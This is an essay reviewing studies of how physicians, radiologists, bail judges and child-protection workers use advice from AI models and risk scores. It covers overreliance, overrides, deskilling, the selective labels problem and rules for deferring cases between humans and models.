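The 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They saw photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each, without a patient history or examination. On their own, they put the right diagnosis first 11.5% of the time. Seeing the model's prediction raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions made almost no difference to their accuracy, and the published abstract describes experienced physicians as "resilient".

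That description is too favorable, because wrong advice could hardly lower the accuracy of a group that is right in only about one case in nine. The physicians also made limited use of good advice. The model was right in about 79% of cases, but after seeing its prediction the physicians put the right diagnosis first in only about 33% and included it among their three diagnoses in about 60%. Many of them probably added the model's suggestion below their own first choice.

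Xu and colleagues also counted "deferential" participants, who were right only in cases where the model was right. This measure works reasonably well for lay people. A lay person who ignored the model and guessed at the group's unaided accuracy would have only about a 9% chance of being wrong in both cases where the model was wrong. The physicians' task was so hard that a physician who ignored the model would have about a 74% chance of being wrong in every case where the model was wrong, and would then count as deferential. For the same reason, the measure will tend to label weaker diagnosticians as deferential whether or not they follow the model. This weakens the comparison with 320 medical students who did the same task, because part of the evidence that students rely more on the model is that more of them were labeled deferential.

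Physicians gained 25.8 points from the prediction alone and 17.7 from the prediction with a written explanation. Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. They did on average, but DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) points out that the difference could easily be due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the study found no evidence of explanations making physicians more accurate.

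The written explanations did help physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between a physician's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with these explanations and 0.08 without the model. This could be useful in a clinic, where physicians who know a diagnosis is uncertain can order a test or call a dermatologist, which they could not do in the experiment.

The preprint and the published abstract differ most on whether the model's answer should come before or after the physician's. The preprint's abstract states that seeing the model's suggestion first led to worse outcomes in both groups when the model was wrong. The published abstract states only that this order "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. The softer wording fits the results better, because final accuracy did not differ by order in either group once everyone had seen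 the same information. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* stresses that physicians deferred more when the model's answer came first, especially if it came with a written explanation. The preprint puts that increase at 19 points, but this figure comes from the same doubtful count of deferential participants.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasons

The most favourable result for explanations comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real patients from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked alone, and the others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a brief comment on each, or a diagnosis with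 step-by-step reasons.

Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasons were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. The other two formats did not significantly improve accuracy over working alone. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasons help physicians spot and correct the model's errors.

But asking GPT-4 for reasons also changed its answers. It was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step and 75% when it gave a single diagnosis, so radiologists who saw the reasons also got better advice. To separate the two effects, Spitzer and colleagues ran a regression that accounted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, and step-by-step reasons still had an advantage. They also compared only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. In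 those cases, radiologists with the reasons were 94.0% accurate and those with a single diagnosis 89.6%, and the reasons had no significant effect. That comparison leaves out some of the cases in which advice made the most difference, so it doesn't show that the reasons were useless.

The rates at which radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4 are more revealing:

| Format | Right diagnosis, sound explanation | Right diagnosis, faulty explanation | Wrong diagnosis, sound explanation | Wrong diagnosis, faulty explanation |
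|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 90.1% | 81.2% | 25.0% | 30.6% |
| List of five (first diagnosis) | 87.7% | 75.0% | 63.3% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 90.8% | 94.0% | no cases | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They caught more errors than those who saw the list of five diagnoses, but the list seems to have made radiologists accept errors they would otherwise have rejected. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so physicians stop looking for others. When the diagnosis was correct but the step-by-step reasons contained mistakes, radiologists still agreed with the diagnosis 94.0% of the time, which suggests that they were checking it against the case more than following the reasons.

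The single-diagnosis and step-by-step formats included only four or five wrong diagnoses, so a couple of unusual patients could change these percentages considerably. GPT-4 is an old model by the end of 2026, but it was still more accurate alone than any group of radiologists.

Spitzer and colleagues also cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when physicians received them before forming their own hypotheses, but did little when they came afterwards. Making physicians judge first, which best protects them from bad advice, may therefore also lead them to make little use of good advice.

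### What explanations do to trust

Explanations sometimes help specialists a little. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports on 76 dermatologists who diagnosed skin lesions using AI predictions with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on diseased and healthy cases, was 82.7% with explanations and 79.9% without. With explanations, 34 dermatologists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same.

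An earlier study of the same kind of system, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that explanations significantly increased dermatologists' trust in the tool and confidence in their own diagnoses, though higher trust does not necessarily mean that they relied on the tool more appropriately.

Rosenbacke, Melhus and colleagues (2024), in *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust*, reviewed ten studies that measured how explanations affected practising clinicians' trust in AI. Explanations raised trust in five studies and made no significant difference in three. In the other two, explanations could raise or lower trust, depending on how clear and coherent they were. All ten studies had a moderate or higher risk of bias. The search ended in March 2023, so the review covers little or nothing on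 chatbots.

Gaube and colleagues measured both accuracy and trust after showing x-rays with correct advice to 117 doctors in internal or emergency medicine and 106 radiologists. For some images, the advice included marks on the x-ray showing the problem's location. The marks made the non-radiologists more accurate but gave radiologists no significant benefit, and they had little or no effect on trust in either group. The marks may have helped the non-radiologists because they are easy to check for doctors who can recognise a problem once they know where to look. Since the advice was correct, the study could not show whether the marks would also have helped doctors reject bad advice.

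Interviews with clinicians suggest why explanations may have no effect. Naiseh and colleagues watched 16 physicians and pharmacists use a system that advised on cancer drugs. Although the clinicians generally favoured explanations, some skipped them because they took too long or seemed redundant, and others misunderstood them or read them only to confirm what they already thought. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that Naiseh's team responded by designing screens that made clinicians stop and confirm a decision, or that showed them a different recommendation to challenge their own.

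### Good advice that physicians reject

Physicians also lose accuracy by rejecting correct advice, though overreliance gets most of the attention in this literature. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, for example, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasounds, half of them from patients with severe aortic stenosis, a narrowing of the valve through which blood leaves the heart. They misdiagnosed 20.6% of the severe cases. When they then had help from a model that had correctly flagged every severe case, they reported faster and more consistently, but their misdiagnosis rate improved only slightly.

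Most of the remaining mistakes were in patients whose valve was severely narrowed although the pressure difference across it was low. These cases are known to be easy to misjudge, because a high pressure difference is the usual sign of severe disease. The model gave the cardiologists the right answer, but they kept to the wrong one. An explanation might have helped by pointing to the measurements that showed the narrowing, but the study did not test one.

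Chatbots have produced the same pattern in general diagnosis. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* attributes such results to physicians rejecting accurate recommendations that contradict their first impressions and accepting inaccurate ones that confirm those impressions. By the override formula, a physician who often disagrees with a model this accurate will usually be wrong.

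In *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pooled the research published up to June 2025, but only ten peer-reviewed studies met their criteria. Across two of these studies, physicians with a language model scored an average of 4.9 points higher on combined measures of diagnosis and treatment than physicians alone. They estimated that the effect in a new setting could be anywhere from a loss of 32 points to a gain of 41. Another pair of studies measured diagnostic accuracy, but their pooled result was too imprecise to rule out either a very large benefit or a very large loss. In studies that also tested the model alone, adding a physician did not always improve the results.

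The meta-analysis is too small to show how often physicians improve on a language model, but it does show that nobody should assume they will. Its studies also used models from mid-2025 or earlier, and more accurate models would leave physicians fewer errors to correct.

Tests on written cases may also underrate physicians. Like most lay participants, physicians in these tests have no information that the model lacks, but in a clinic they can ask another question or notice that the patient is short of breath. On the other hand, physicians in an experiment have time to concentrate on each case and know that someone is checking their answers.

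### Loss of skill

A physician can correctly override a model only if they can do at least part of the task without it. Routine use of the model may weaken that ability. Most of the direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a physician examines the large bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A common measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the physician finds at least one adenoma.

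Software that marks suspicious tissue on the screen during the examination can raise this share. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which it rose, from 40.4% to 54.8% in one and from 20.3% to 29.1% in the other. Physicians can check each mark immediately by looking at the tissue.

A 2025 study in Poland examined how physicians who had become used to such software performed without it. They found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before the software was introduced and in 22.4% of unaided examinations after a period of routine use, a relative drop of about a fifth. Sánchez treats this as a warning sign, not proof. The study compared two periods without random assignment, so a change in the patients or in working conditions could account for some or all of the drop. It also can't show how long any loss of skill would last.

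In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 physicians at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each physician worked without the AI software, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which physicians found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that tracks the adenoma rate and needs no laboratory analysis.

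| Share of examinations with a polyp of 5 mm or more | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced physicians | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced physicians | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced physicians found more polyps while they had the software. After the researchers removed it, neither group's performance differed significantly from its starting level. The less experienced physicians appeared to keep some of their gain, but this almost disappeared once the researchers adjusted for which physician did each examination. The trial therefore found no loss of skill and no learning.

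The trial does not fully contradict the Polish result. For experienced physicians, its margin of error includes a fall from about 28% to 23%, so it only narrowly rules out a drop as large as the Polish one, and it used a slightly different measure. Exposure to the software was also short, averaging about 180 examinations for the experienced physicians and 90 for the less experienced ones. Three of the less experienced physicians did 25 or fewer examinations after the software was removed. The experienced physicians gained nothing from the software while they had it, so they may never have come to depend on it.

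Like the Polish study, the trial had no comparison group that worked without the software throughout, so changes over time could have hidden a small loss or produced a false one. A hospital that already uses such software could help settle the matter by switching it off for a random sample of examinations each month and tracking whether its physicians' unaided detection rate falls.

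## Judges and child-protection workers using risk scores

Unlike the physicians in those experiments, bail judges often receive advice that they could have worked out themselves. Many American courts give the judge a points score, based on a few recorded facts, that estimates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge then makes the decision. Courts have used these scores for years, so bail is the best place to see how professionals use an interpretable model when their decisions affect real people.

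### Nine facts, three scores and a recommendation

The best-known tool is the Public Safety Assessment (PSA). An assessor looks up nine facts: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, court dates missed in the past two years, older missed dates, and any earlier sentence to incarceration. According to APPR's court guidance, *How the PSA Works*, four of these facts count towards a score for failing to appear, seven towards a score for a new arrest, and five towards a score for a new violent arrest. For example, a pending charge counts towards all three scores, while a court date missed three years ago counts only towards the score for failing to appear.

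Each factor earns points according to how strongly it predicts the outcome. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) traces the weights to a regression on 750,000 cases. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), they appear to be odds ratios (the number by which a factor multiplies the odds of the outcome) rounded to whole numbers. The maximum totals are 7 points for failing to appear, 13 for a new arrest and 7 for a violent one (Stanford Law School, 2019). The first two totals then become scores from 1 to 6, and the third becomes a "violence flag" that is either present or absent.

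A local policy turns these predictions into advice by matching each combination of scores to conditions of release, so two counties can give different advice about the same defendant. APPR's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) tells courts never to include detention or money bail in that policy. In 2017, Dane County, Wisconsin, had adopted an earlier version of such a policy that recommended cash bail for some people.

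The PSA is about as readable as the stroke score. APPR forbids assessors to add up the points by hand, because people make mistakes, but it requires the court's report to show the result for every factor. A defence lawyer can therefore spot a conviction that belongs to somebody else and redo the sum. The judge usually knows much that the score leaves out, such as the strength of the evidence and the defendant's housing, job and health. PBS Wisconsin describes a hearing in Dane County for a man with three pending misdemeanour cases and a missed court date. The prosecution wanted $300 in cash, and the defence wanted release without payment. The court official called it "a close call" and followed the PSA, which favoured release.

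### The outcomes that nobody sees

It is hard to tell whether that official, or any other, decides well. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 12 of them miss court or face a new arrest. A tool would also have released 80, but some of them are people the judge kept in jail, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's decision determines which outcomes can be observed.

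One way to estimate how detained people would have behaved if released is to assume they would have behaved like released people with the same score. This fails if judges detain people for reasons missing from the data, such as a threat described in a police report. The alternative is to calculate the results under two extreme assumptions, first that every detained person would have behaved well and then that every one would have offended. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, did this for the judges of one city and found that the share who did worse than the city's tool could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

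A second difficulty is what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call omitted payoffs. A judge passing sentence may care about punishment and deterrence as well as risk, so a decision that looks like a bad forecast may serve another purpose. Bail is simpler. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

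Angelova and colleagues worked around the missing outcomes by using differences between judges. Their data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city used its own points tool, not the PSA. Defendants could collect up to 73 points for the risk of missing court and 30 for the risk of a new arrest, and the tool condensed each total to a score from 1 to 6. It recommended detaining defendants who scored 6 for new arrest and releasing everyone else, often with regular check-ins. Judges saw only the condensed scores, but they had training in the points system and a list of all the factors, so they could work out the full totals themselves. The tool's simplicity seems to have reduced its accuracy little, since the scores predicted misconduct about as well as a set of boosted trees.

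The judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the recommendations to detain, or 18% of all recommendations. To assess these overrides, the team used the court's rota, which in effect assigned judges to defendants at random within each shift. Some judges release nearly everyone below a given score, so their defendants show how that whole group behaves when released, including people a stricter judge would have detained. For each cut-off, the team plotted the judges' release rates against the misconduct rates of the people they released, then extended a line fitted to the points to a release rate of 100%. This gave an estimate of the misconduct rate if the tool alone released everyone below that cut-off.

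The team then compared each judge with the tool at the judge's own release rate. This comparison counts against judges only if they choose the wrong people to release, not if they are stricter or more lenient than the tool's designers.

About 90% of judges did worse than the tool, and 69% did worse than they would have by releasing the same number of people at random. Misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a rearrest, was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the tool, a relative increase of 15%. The judges released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those released committed misconduct. If the court had released everybody, the estimated rate would have been 14.7%. These figures imply that the detained defendants would have had a lower rate than those released, only about 9%, but I wouldn't rely on that estimate, because the margin of error around 14.7% is wide enough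 to put the detained group's rate above 20%.

The finding that the other 10% of judges beat the tool gets the most attention, but that share is also uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly zero to about 20%. A judge's record in the first half of their cases predicted their record in the second half fairly well, with a correlation of 0.64 after the team allowed for statistical noise, so the differences between judges are not just luck.

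The better judges override as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants who are similar on the recorded facts. In the override formula, the two groups differ in *r* but not in *d*. The team also trained a model to imitate the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed their imitation, so whatever they added from outside the record helped. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so what they added was mostly noise.

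A survey of the judges suggests what those additions were. The better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and whether the defendant could afford bail, while the weaker ones gave more weight to demographic factors, including race. Court records show that the weaker judges also gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little. After they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by as much as 12 points in the following shifts, according to a chart in NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

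This account of the good judges is weaker than it sounds, because the "high-skill" group in these comparisons includes every judge with more than about a one-in-ten chance of having beaten the tool, not just the 10% who did. Some judges in the group probably did worse than the tool. The comparison therefore shows what separates the worst judges from the rest more clearly than how to beat a points score.

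The court's procedures also left little chance for private information to improve decisions. Judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes. The defendant appeared by video, and the judge typically asked no questions. The report did contain facts that the tool did not use, including warnings from pretrial officers, but judges might have learned more by questioning the defendant.

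Angelova and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Abaluck and colleagues of how physicians treat atrial fibrillation, the disease the stroke score is for. It found that most departures from the guidelines had no measurable justification in how patients respond to treatment, and that many physicians chose no better than chance. Angelova and colleagues also cite Finkelstein and colleagues, who found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medicines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Both findings fit the pattern among the judges, in which a few experts may have good reasons to depart from a rule and most do not.

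### The Dane County trial

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, Dane County ran an experiment in which the court official received the PSA in a random half of first hearings. The official chose between a signature bond, which lets the defendant leave without paying, and cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) analysed interim data on 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total.

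Random assignment partly solves the selective labels problem, because it lets researchers measure how the PSA changes the judge's errors without knowing the error rate itself. Suppose the judge sees the PSA for one group of 1,000 defendants but not for another. Chance makes the groups alike, so about the same number in each would behave well on a signature bond, although nobody knows that number. If the judge gives signature bonds to 600 of these well-behaved people without the PSA and 620 with it, the PSA has spared 20 people unnecessary cash bail, whatever the total. Researchers can't measure this change for the PSA acting alone, because it didn't set bail for any group of defendants. The team could only calculate upper and lower limits for that comparison.

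Seeing the PSA did not detectably improve the judge's decisions, but it did move them slightly toward the PSA's recommendations. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in 69.9% of cases when the judge hadn't seen the PSA and 75.5% when the judge had.

In the published counts, the judge who had seen the PSA rejected 48% of its recommendations for cash bail and 11% of its recommendations for a signature bond, close to the 54% and 12% in the other city. When the judge had not seen the PSA, the decisions still differed from its recommendations in 57% and 15% of such cases. Most of the overrides were therefore disagreements that would have existed anyway, and a court that counts overrides to measure how much its judges think about the advice will badly overestimate it.

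The PSA alone would have imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judge, and it was clearly less accurate overall when the team counted only new violent arrests as misconduct. For missed court dates, the judge clearly does better only if an unnecessary demand for cash is at least 1.63 times as bad as a wrongly lenient release. The team also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an opaque language model from 2024, which was harsher than the judge too. But nobody had trained Llama 3 on bail outcomes, so its result is only weak evidence of how an opaque tool built for bail decisions would perform.

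Ben-Michael and colleagues present these results as an illustration of their method, not as the trial's final analysis. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) summarises the final report, which has similar findings. Among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5, signature bonds fell from 58% to 45% when the official could see the PSA. Yet 28% of all defendants in the PSA group were arrested again, against 27% in the other group, and the differences in missed court dates, days in jail and racial fairness were no larger than chance would produce. The county began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in January 2020, four years before the final report, as Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced in *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*.

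### Why both results can be true

The tool outperformed nearly all the judges in one place but did worse than the judge in the other. The studies differ in almost every way that could matter.

| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The city's own, built on local data | The PSA, built on data from elsewhere |
| Deciders | 62 judges | One judge |
| Decision | Release or detention | Signature bond or cash bail |
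| Misconduct | Any missed court date or new arrest | Each kind separately |
| Strictness of the tool | Matched to each judge's release rate | As the county's policy set it |
| Judges without the tool | None in the data | A random half of cases |

Strictness probably explains a good part of the contradiction. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of the Dane County cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%. A tool that recommends cash bail more often will recommend it unnecessarily more often, even if it ranks defendants by risk as well as the judge does. The definition of an error makes this worse, because the recommendation reflects three risks together with local policy, but the team scored it against one outcome at a time. Only 5% of cases led to a new violent arrest. The trial's poor result applies to the county's recommendation. The underlying ranking might have done better at the judge's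 own rate of cash bail, which is how Angelova's team tested the other tool.

Whether a judge outperforms a risk score also depends on the quality of the score, since an ordinary judge can beat a weak one. The city's scores tracked misconduct closely, while Danser and colleagues report that people with high and low PSA scores in Dane County missed court at surprisingly similar rates. The Dane County result also comes from only one judge, so we can't tell whether it applies to the county's other judges. If they vary as much as judges in the city, the next one could easily do worse than the PSA.

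Only the Dane County study can show whether the tool helped judges, and it found no augmentation. The city study has no cases in which judges worked without the tool, and they may have been even worse before they had it. Neither study found synergy for the average decision.

Danser and colleagues suggest another reason for the lack of effect. They estimate that bail changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants, and that the rest would have turned up in court, or offended, whatever the official ordered. If that is right, even perfect forecasts could not have reduced misconduct much in Dane County, whoever made the final decision.

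### Advice as cover

Judges may also follow a recommendation that gives them no new information about the defendant. Bail judges in Kentucky already saw whether a defendant was predicted to be at low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new policy added a recommendation not to set money bail for anyone at low or moderate risk. The risk calculation did not change, so a judge who used the tool only to forecast behaviour had no reason to decide differently.

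Albright compared these cases with high-risk ones, which got no such recommendation. Decisions without money bail rose by about 50% for low and moderate risks. Some of that rise came from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the policy made them look. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the border between moderate and high risk. Judges could tell without a tool that people on misdemeanour charges with no risk factors were low risks, yet lenient decisions rose for them too, by about 15 percentage points.

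Albright argues that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the official advice was to release, which shifts some of the blame to the people who designed the recommendation. The results fit this explanation well, but they would also fit if judges simply deferred to what they took to be official policy. Either way, a rise in agreement with a tool is poor evidence that people find its predictions convincing. There is also no obvious reason why an interpretable model would shield judges from blame more than an opaque one with the same official endorsement.

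Judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the people the tool recommended jailing. The tool could not protect them from blame for those decisions, so a wish for such protection cannot fully explain how judges use risk scores.

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have had "at most modest effects" on bail and sentencing. They note that judges often override the tools, and they see no sign that judges rely on them too much. In Virginia, one sentencing tool lost influence over time. The evidence on effects is fairly thin. One meta-analysis pooled 22 observational studies and found small reductions in incarceration and reoffending, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

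I think the reviewers worry too little about overreliance. A judge can reject half of a tool's harsh recommendations and still accept bad ones among the rest. Frequent overrides rule out blind obedience but not this subtler kind of overreliance.

In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found only one advanced machine-learning tool in real use for predicting crime, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Nearly everything known about judges and algorithms comes from tools that do fairly simple sums, not from opaque models. Researchers have simulated what an opaque model could achieve on its own, and in one simulation crime fell by up to 24.7% with no increase in jailing. But no judge took part, so the simulation doesn't show what would happen if the model advised one.

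### A glitch in Allegheny County

Child-protection agencies have gone further in using models that their users can't follow. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, hotline workers decide whether to send an investigator when someone reports possible abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, they have seen a risk score from 1 to 20 when making that decision.

Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, describe how the child-protection tool produces its risk score. One model estimates the chance that the authorities will place a child outside the home, and another estimates the chance of a further call about the child. Both use welfare, criminal justice and behavioural health records for everyone in the case. The tool turns each estimate into a score and shows the highest one across both models and all the children. If the scores are 15 for a further call and 17 for placement,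 the worker sees 17. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

This score is much harder to interpret than the PSA. The worker can't tell from a score of 17 which child or which model it came from, or which of hundreds of data items raised it. But the worker has heard the call and can open the underlying records.

After the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had wrongly returned zeros, so the tool had shown incorrect scores for some families. This was useful to researchers because it introduced errors into real work without anyone's knowledge. De-Arteaga and the other two researchers first studied the errors in a 2020 paper. The later work repeats the test with stronger statistical methods and adds an analysis of race and income.

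After workers began using the tool, their decisions moved closer to its scores, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. When the score was too low, they still tended to send an investigator. They did slightly worse when overriding a mistaken score required a supervisor's approval, which suggests that making overrides harder also makes workers more likely to follow bad advice.

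This is the best evidence from real work that people can catch a model's errors without following its calculation. They probably did so by looking at the same facts themselves and noticing, for example, that a low score didn't fit a thick file on the family. This kind of check can catch wrong inputs when the user can see the correct ones, as with the blood pressure reading from another patient's chart. It would not catch a wrong weight inside the model.

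Many of the errors were small, which limits the result. A score counted as wrong if it differed from the one the tool should have shown, so the study doesn't establish that the overrides were better for the children. Workers who mostly read the file and paid little attention to the score would have produced a similar pattern.

The team also found that racial and economic gaps in how often families were investigated were about the same after the tool was introduced as before. The gaps were substantially smaller than they would have been if decisions had followed the score alone, apparently because workers also used other information. This supports keeping the workers in the process, though a smaller gap doesn't by itself show that the right families were investigated.

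### A randomised trial in Colorado

The strongest field evidence for pairing a human with a model comes from a similar tool in a Colorado county. In *Better Together*, Grimon and Mills (2025) followed 4,681 children whose families came to the agency's attention between November 2020 and March 2022. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday to decide which families to investigate. For a random half of families, they could look up a score from 1 to 20 for the risk that a child would enter foster care within two years. They didn't have to look, but their notes show they did in at least 73% of cases.

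The researchers measured harm with hospital records, which avoids much of the selective labels problem because hospitals record a child's injury whether or not anyone investigated the family. Injury-related admissions fell by 21% when teams had access to the score, from about 17 per 100 children to 13. If the tool did nothing, chance would produce a difference that large about 7% of the time. A combined index of six kinds of hospital visit also improved by 0.05 standard deviations, a difference that chance would produce just under 5% of the time. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not how to combine them.

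This evidence is not overwhelming, and I would want to see results from a second county before relying on it. For 11% of the children in the group with access, workers tried to look up the score but a technical problem stopped them. Those children fared about the same as the control group, which makes the evidence more believable.

The teams seem to have become better at picking out the children who were in danger, whatever their score. They carried out no more investigations than before and didn't shift investigations towards children with high scores, so the improvement did not come from following the score. Grimon and Mills think the score saved the teams from having to piece together a family's history, which left them more attention for the new allegation. The meeting notes support this, as they record more discussion of family structure and of what had changed at home.

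By design, the team had information about the allegation that the model lacked. The county couldn't feed the text of new reports into the model, so the score summarized past records and the team assessed the new report. The training made clear that a child with no history but a clear allegation of sexual abuse must get an investigation however low the score, and that a child with a long history should not get one if the new report doesn't describe abuse or neglect. The bail judges had no comparable additional information. They read a form alone, and the score already included most of the useful information on it.

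Grimon and Mills also estimate that teams with the score did better than the score would have done by itself, which would be synergy. This estimate rests on simulations because the law ruled out a trial in which the model decided. They also found that teams who couldn't see the score were about 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child with a below-average score than a non-Black child with a similar score. Among teams who could see it, the gap almost disappeared. These findings on race are even less certain than the simulated estimate, because the sample included only 170 Black children and the smallest group in the comparison had 23.

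The Colorado model is a weighted sum, like the PSA, but its inputs come from a pool of several hundred facts, and the county does not disclose which ones it uses. Workers knew what kinds of information went in and what the score predicted, but nobody told them why a particular child scored 18. The model was opaque to them by the standard of the stroke score, yet they still used it well, apparently because they knew what it left out. No group in the trial had a readable score, so we can't tell whether seeing the reasons would have helped these teams further or distracted them from the case, as with the apartment prices.

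## Alternatives to a human decision in every case

The Colorado teams seem to have done well because the score and the people served different purposes. Institutions can divide the work more formally by letting the model decide some cases alone, withholding its advice in others, or requiring staff to follow its advice. Each arrangement relies less on people's ability to spot the model's errors in individual cases, which was weak in the experiments.

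### Sending each case to whoever errs less

The simplest deferral rule gives each kind of case to whichever of the model and the human errs less often on it. In an invented example, a hospital groups 1,000 chest X-rays by the model's estimated probability of disease. It knows from past cases how many errors to expect from the model and from the human in each group.

| Model's estimate | X-rays | Model's errors | Radiologists' errors | Who decides |
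|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease very unlikely | 600 | 12 | 36 | Model |
| Unclear | 300 | 90 | 60 | Radiologist |
| Disease very likely | 100 | 10 | 12 | Model |
| All | 1,000 | 112 | 108 | |

The model alone would make 112 errors and the radiologists alone 108. Under the rule, there would be 82 errors, the radiologists would read only 300 X-rays, and nobody would have to override a decision. Accuracy improves because the model does better in some groups and the radiologists do better in others, so a hospital whose radiologists did better in every group would gain no accuracy from the rule.

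The rule needs calibrated confidence, which means that when the model gives patients a 5% chance of disease, about 5% of them have it. Suppose the hospital buys a new scanner and the model's errors in the first group rise from 12 to 48. The rule would then make 118 errors, more than the radiologists would make alone, and nobody would read the X-rays on which the new errors occur. Researchers found such a shift when they ran Google's mammography system at 12 British screening sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough to require new thresholds, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*.

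Unless a hospital also sends a random sample of the model's cases to a radiologist, it loses the means to check the model. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* makes this point about eye-screening software that American regulators have authorised to diagnose diabetic eye disease without a clinician. The software widens access to screening, but its designers give up the continual feedback that clinicians would have given.

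The rule must also account for where the humans err. A blurred X-ray may be hard for both the model and the radiologist, so sending people every case on which the model is unsure may not reduce errors. If the radiologists got 105 of the 300 unclear X-rays wrong instead of 60, the rule would result in 127 errors, more than the model alone. *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), a review, concludes that a plain confidence threshold is good enough only under restrictive conditions.

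*Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help* (2026) describes an experiment with an exploring robot that predicts whether it can recover by itself and whether a person could help. The robot asks for help mostly when it is unlikely to recover alone and a person is likely to be able to help. Teams with this robot explored more ground than teams whose robot asked at a fixed threshold or never asked, and the robot's requests succeeded more often.

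### Radiologists beside the model

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative comparison of deferral with ordinary advice. In the study, 227 professional radiologists assessed chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each case, they saw a neural network's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both, or neither. The network had only the X-ray, so only the radiologists could use the history. The team measured accuracy against the assessments of five experienced chest specialists.

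The network was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing the patient's history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the standard. When they saw the network's probabilities, their estimates moved towards those probabilities but did not improve on average. The advice improved their estimates when the network was confident that a disease was absent and made them worse when it was unsure.

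Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. One is that radiologists gave the advice too little weight. The equation that best fits their behaviour is

log(final odds) = 0.26 × (network's evidence) + 0.88 × log(radiologist's own odds),

where the evidence is also on a logarithmic scale and an ideal reader would give both terms a weight of 1. Evidence that should multiply the odds of disease by ten therefore multiplied them by only about 1.8.

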